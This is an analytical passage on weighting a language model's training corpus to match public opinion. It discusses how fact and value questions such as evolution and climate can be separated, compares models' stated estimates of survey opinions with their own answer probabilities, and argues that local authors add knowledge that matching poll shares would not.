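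The developer could try to prevent this by weighting passages instead of documents, so that factual claims match the evidence and value judgements match the poll. But writers often make both at once. Someone who calls the minimum wage a "job killer" is predicting an effect and condemning the policy. The developer would also need to decide what the evidence shows about jobs, which brings back the problem of choosing experts.

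Pollsters have treated human evolution both as a question of fact and as a question of opinion. Eurobarometer scored the statement that humans developed from earlier species as true, and counted the 27% of Europeans who rejected it as wrong. The Canadian firm Research Co. asked which statement came closest to "your own point of view", according to NCSE's *A new poll of Canadians and Americans on evolution and creationism*. In the United States, 47% chose evolution and 39% said that God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years, according to Research Co.'s *Canadians and Americans at Odds on Origin of Humans on Earth* (2026). A developer who treated this as a question of viewpoint would want about 45% of the model's answers to favour creation, which is creation's share of those two responses.

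Survey results also depend on the answers offered. Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* reports a 2024 survey that offered a third option, evolution with God's guidance, which 34% of Americans chose. Another 24% chose evolution without God, so 58% accepted that humans evolved. A developer could sensibly treat evolution as a fact and God's role in it as a matter of belief. But the 37% who chose creation would reject that division, because for them the two can't be separated.

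Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to keep politics out of a dataset. Fulay and colleagues classed 35 science questions about climate change as political and removed them, although they describe such items as mostly factual. This was reasonable because they wanted to test the effect of facts without political content. But if a developer used their classification to choose which answers should match public opinion, climate science would be included, and 38% of answers would say that climate change is mostly natural.

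Sorting appears feasible to some extent. Lee and colleagues had four language models identify economic questions on which the two sides would expect different results, then asked two economics professors to check a sample of 126. One accepted about 94% of the classifications and the other about 98%. However, the professors judged whether the models' labels were reasonable rather than producing their own, and a panel of union officials or business owners might have disagreed more. It is also easier to agree that a question is contested than to agree on how far evidence could settle the dispute.

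The developer could leave every doubtful question off the list. That would avoid adding many errors, but it would also exclude many questions about crime, climate and economic policy, where the existing mix of opinions causes the most concern. It seems better to separate the factual and value parts of a question where possible and publish the decisions so that others can challenge them. Even then, someone who loses the argument about the facts will have a reason to claim that the question was really about values.

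### Reporting an opinion without adopting it

Another reply is that an assistant can explain a view without adopting it. If it can tell a user that 39% of Europeans believe antibiotics kill viruses, and that they are mistaken, then its training text can include the public's errors without the assistant giving them as its own answers.

*Speak vs. Know* gives some evidence that a model's estimates of people's opinions can differ from the answers it gives. The paper compares a model's behaviour distribution, the probability it gives to each answer, with its knowledge distribution, the percentages it writes when asked to estimate people's answers. The researchers asked three models to represent people from each of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. The most likely answer differed between the two distributions on 37% of questions. The table shows how close each distribution is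 to the real survey results, using the same score as OpinionQA.

| Model | Behaviour | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.765 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.804 | 0.865 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.779 | 0.843 |

The written estimates were closer to public opinion mainly because they were more spread out. The models' own answers put too much probability on one or two options. The most likely answers from the two methods were about equally close to the public's.

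Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a model how likely a biased coin was to land on heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities the model gave to heads and tails were badly wrong, even though the correct figure was in the prompt. Yet it could write down that figure and produce a realistic series of 30 flips. On survey questions, GPT-4's answer probabilities were further from the real results than if it had made every answer equally likely, but its written estimates of those results were much closer.

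Like the earlier test of GPT-4o mini, these results support the argument that an accurate model can still report which errors are common. To train a model to do this, a developer can add poll reports to the corpus instead of giving extra weight to pages that repeat the errors. A report that four in ten Europeans are wrong about antibiotics, for example, is true and includes the correction.

However, these studies asked about opinions, and the models mostly answered as members of a group. The results don't show that a model trained on many false claims would keep them out of its own answers. A base model is especially likely to repeat them. If a prompt reads like a page by someone who takes antibiotics for colds, the most likely next sentence may well be false.

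The estimates can also look better informed than they are. Of all the countries and regions compared, OLMo's written percentages matched opinion in Mongolia second most closely, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. *Speak vs. Know* points out that Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options. An even spread may also have made early base models look close to poorer Americans.

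### When more authors make a model more accurate

A corpus can become more accurate when its writers better match the population, because people know things about their own lives and surroundings that others don't. Suppose a road in a rural district floods every rainy season. Tourists who visited in the dry season wrote 20 pages saying that the road is open all year. Residents wrote five pages, four of which say that it closes. The correct pages make up 16% of the total. If the developer gives the residents' pages ten times as much weight, their weighted share rises to 57%.

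Crime polls may show the same effect. The Good Men Project reports that in an October 2026 Gallup poll, 33% of Americans said crime had risen in their own area and 46% said it had risen nationally. Americans have been more pessimistic about the country than about their own neighbourhoods for decades. Crime was falling nationally, so the local answers may well be more accurate, but crime did rise in some places and the poll can't show which respondents were right.

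The same reasoning applies to much of the text that developers' filters tend to remove. Home inspectors' pages often scored badly in the *AboutMe* study, but a home inspector probably knows more about damp in old houses than a correspondent does. Pages in Hausa may contain details about markets and farming in northern Nigeria that are not on any English page.

This is a good argument for collecting text from more people, but a weak argument for matching their opinions. The residents' pages improve the model because the residents have seen the road, not because they make up a certain share of the country. If a developer polled the whole country about the road and matched the result, the guesses of people who had never been there would outweigh the residents' knowledge.
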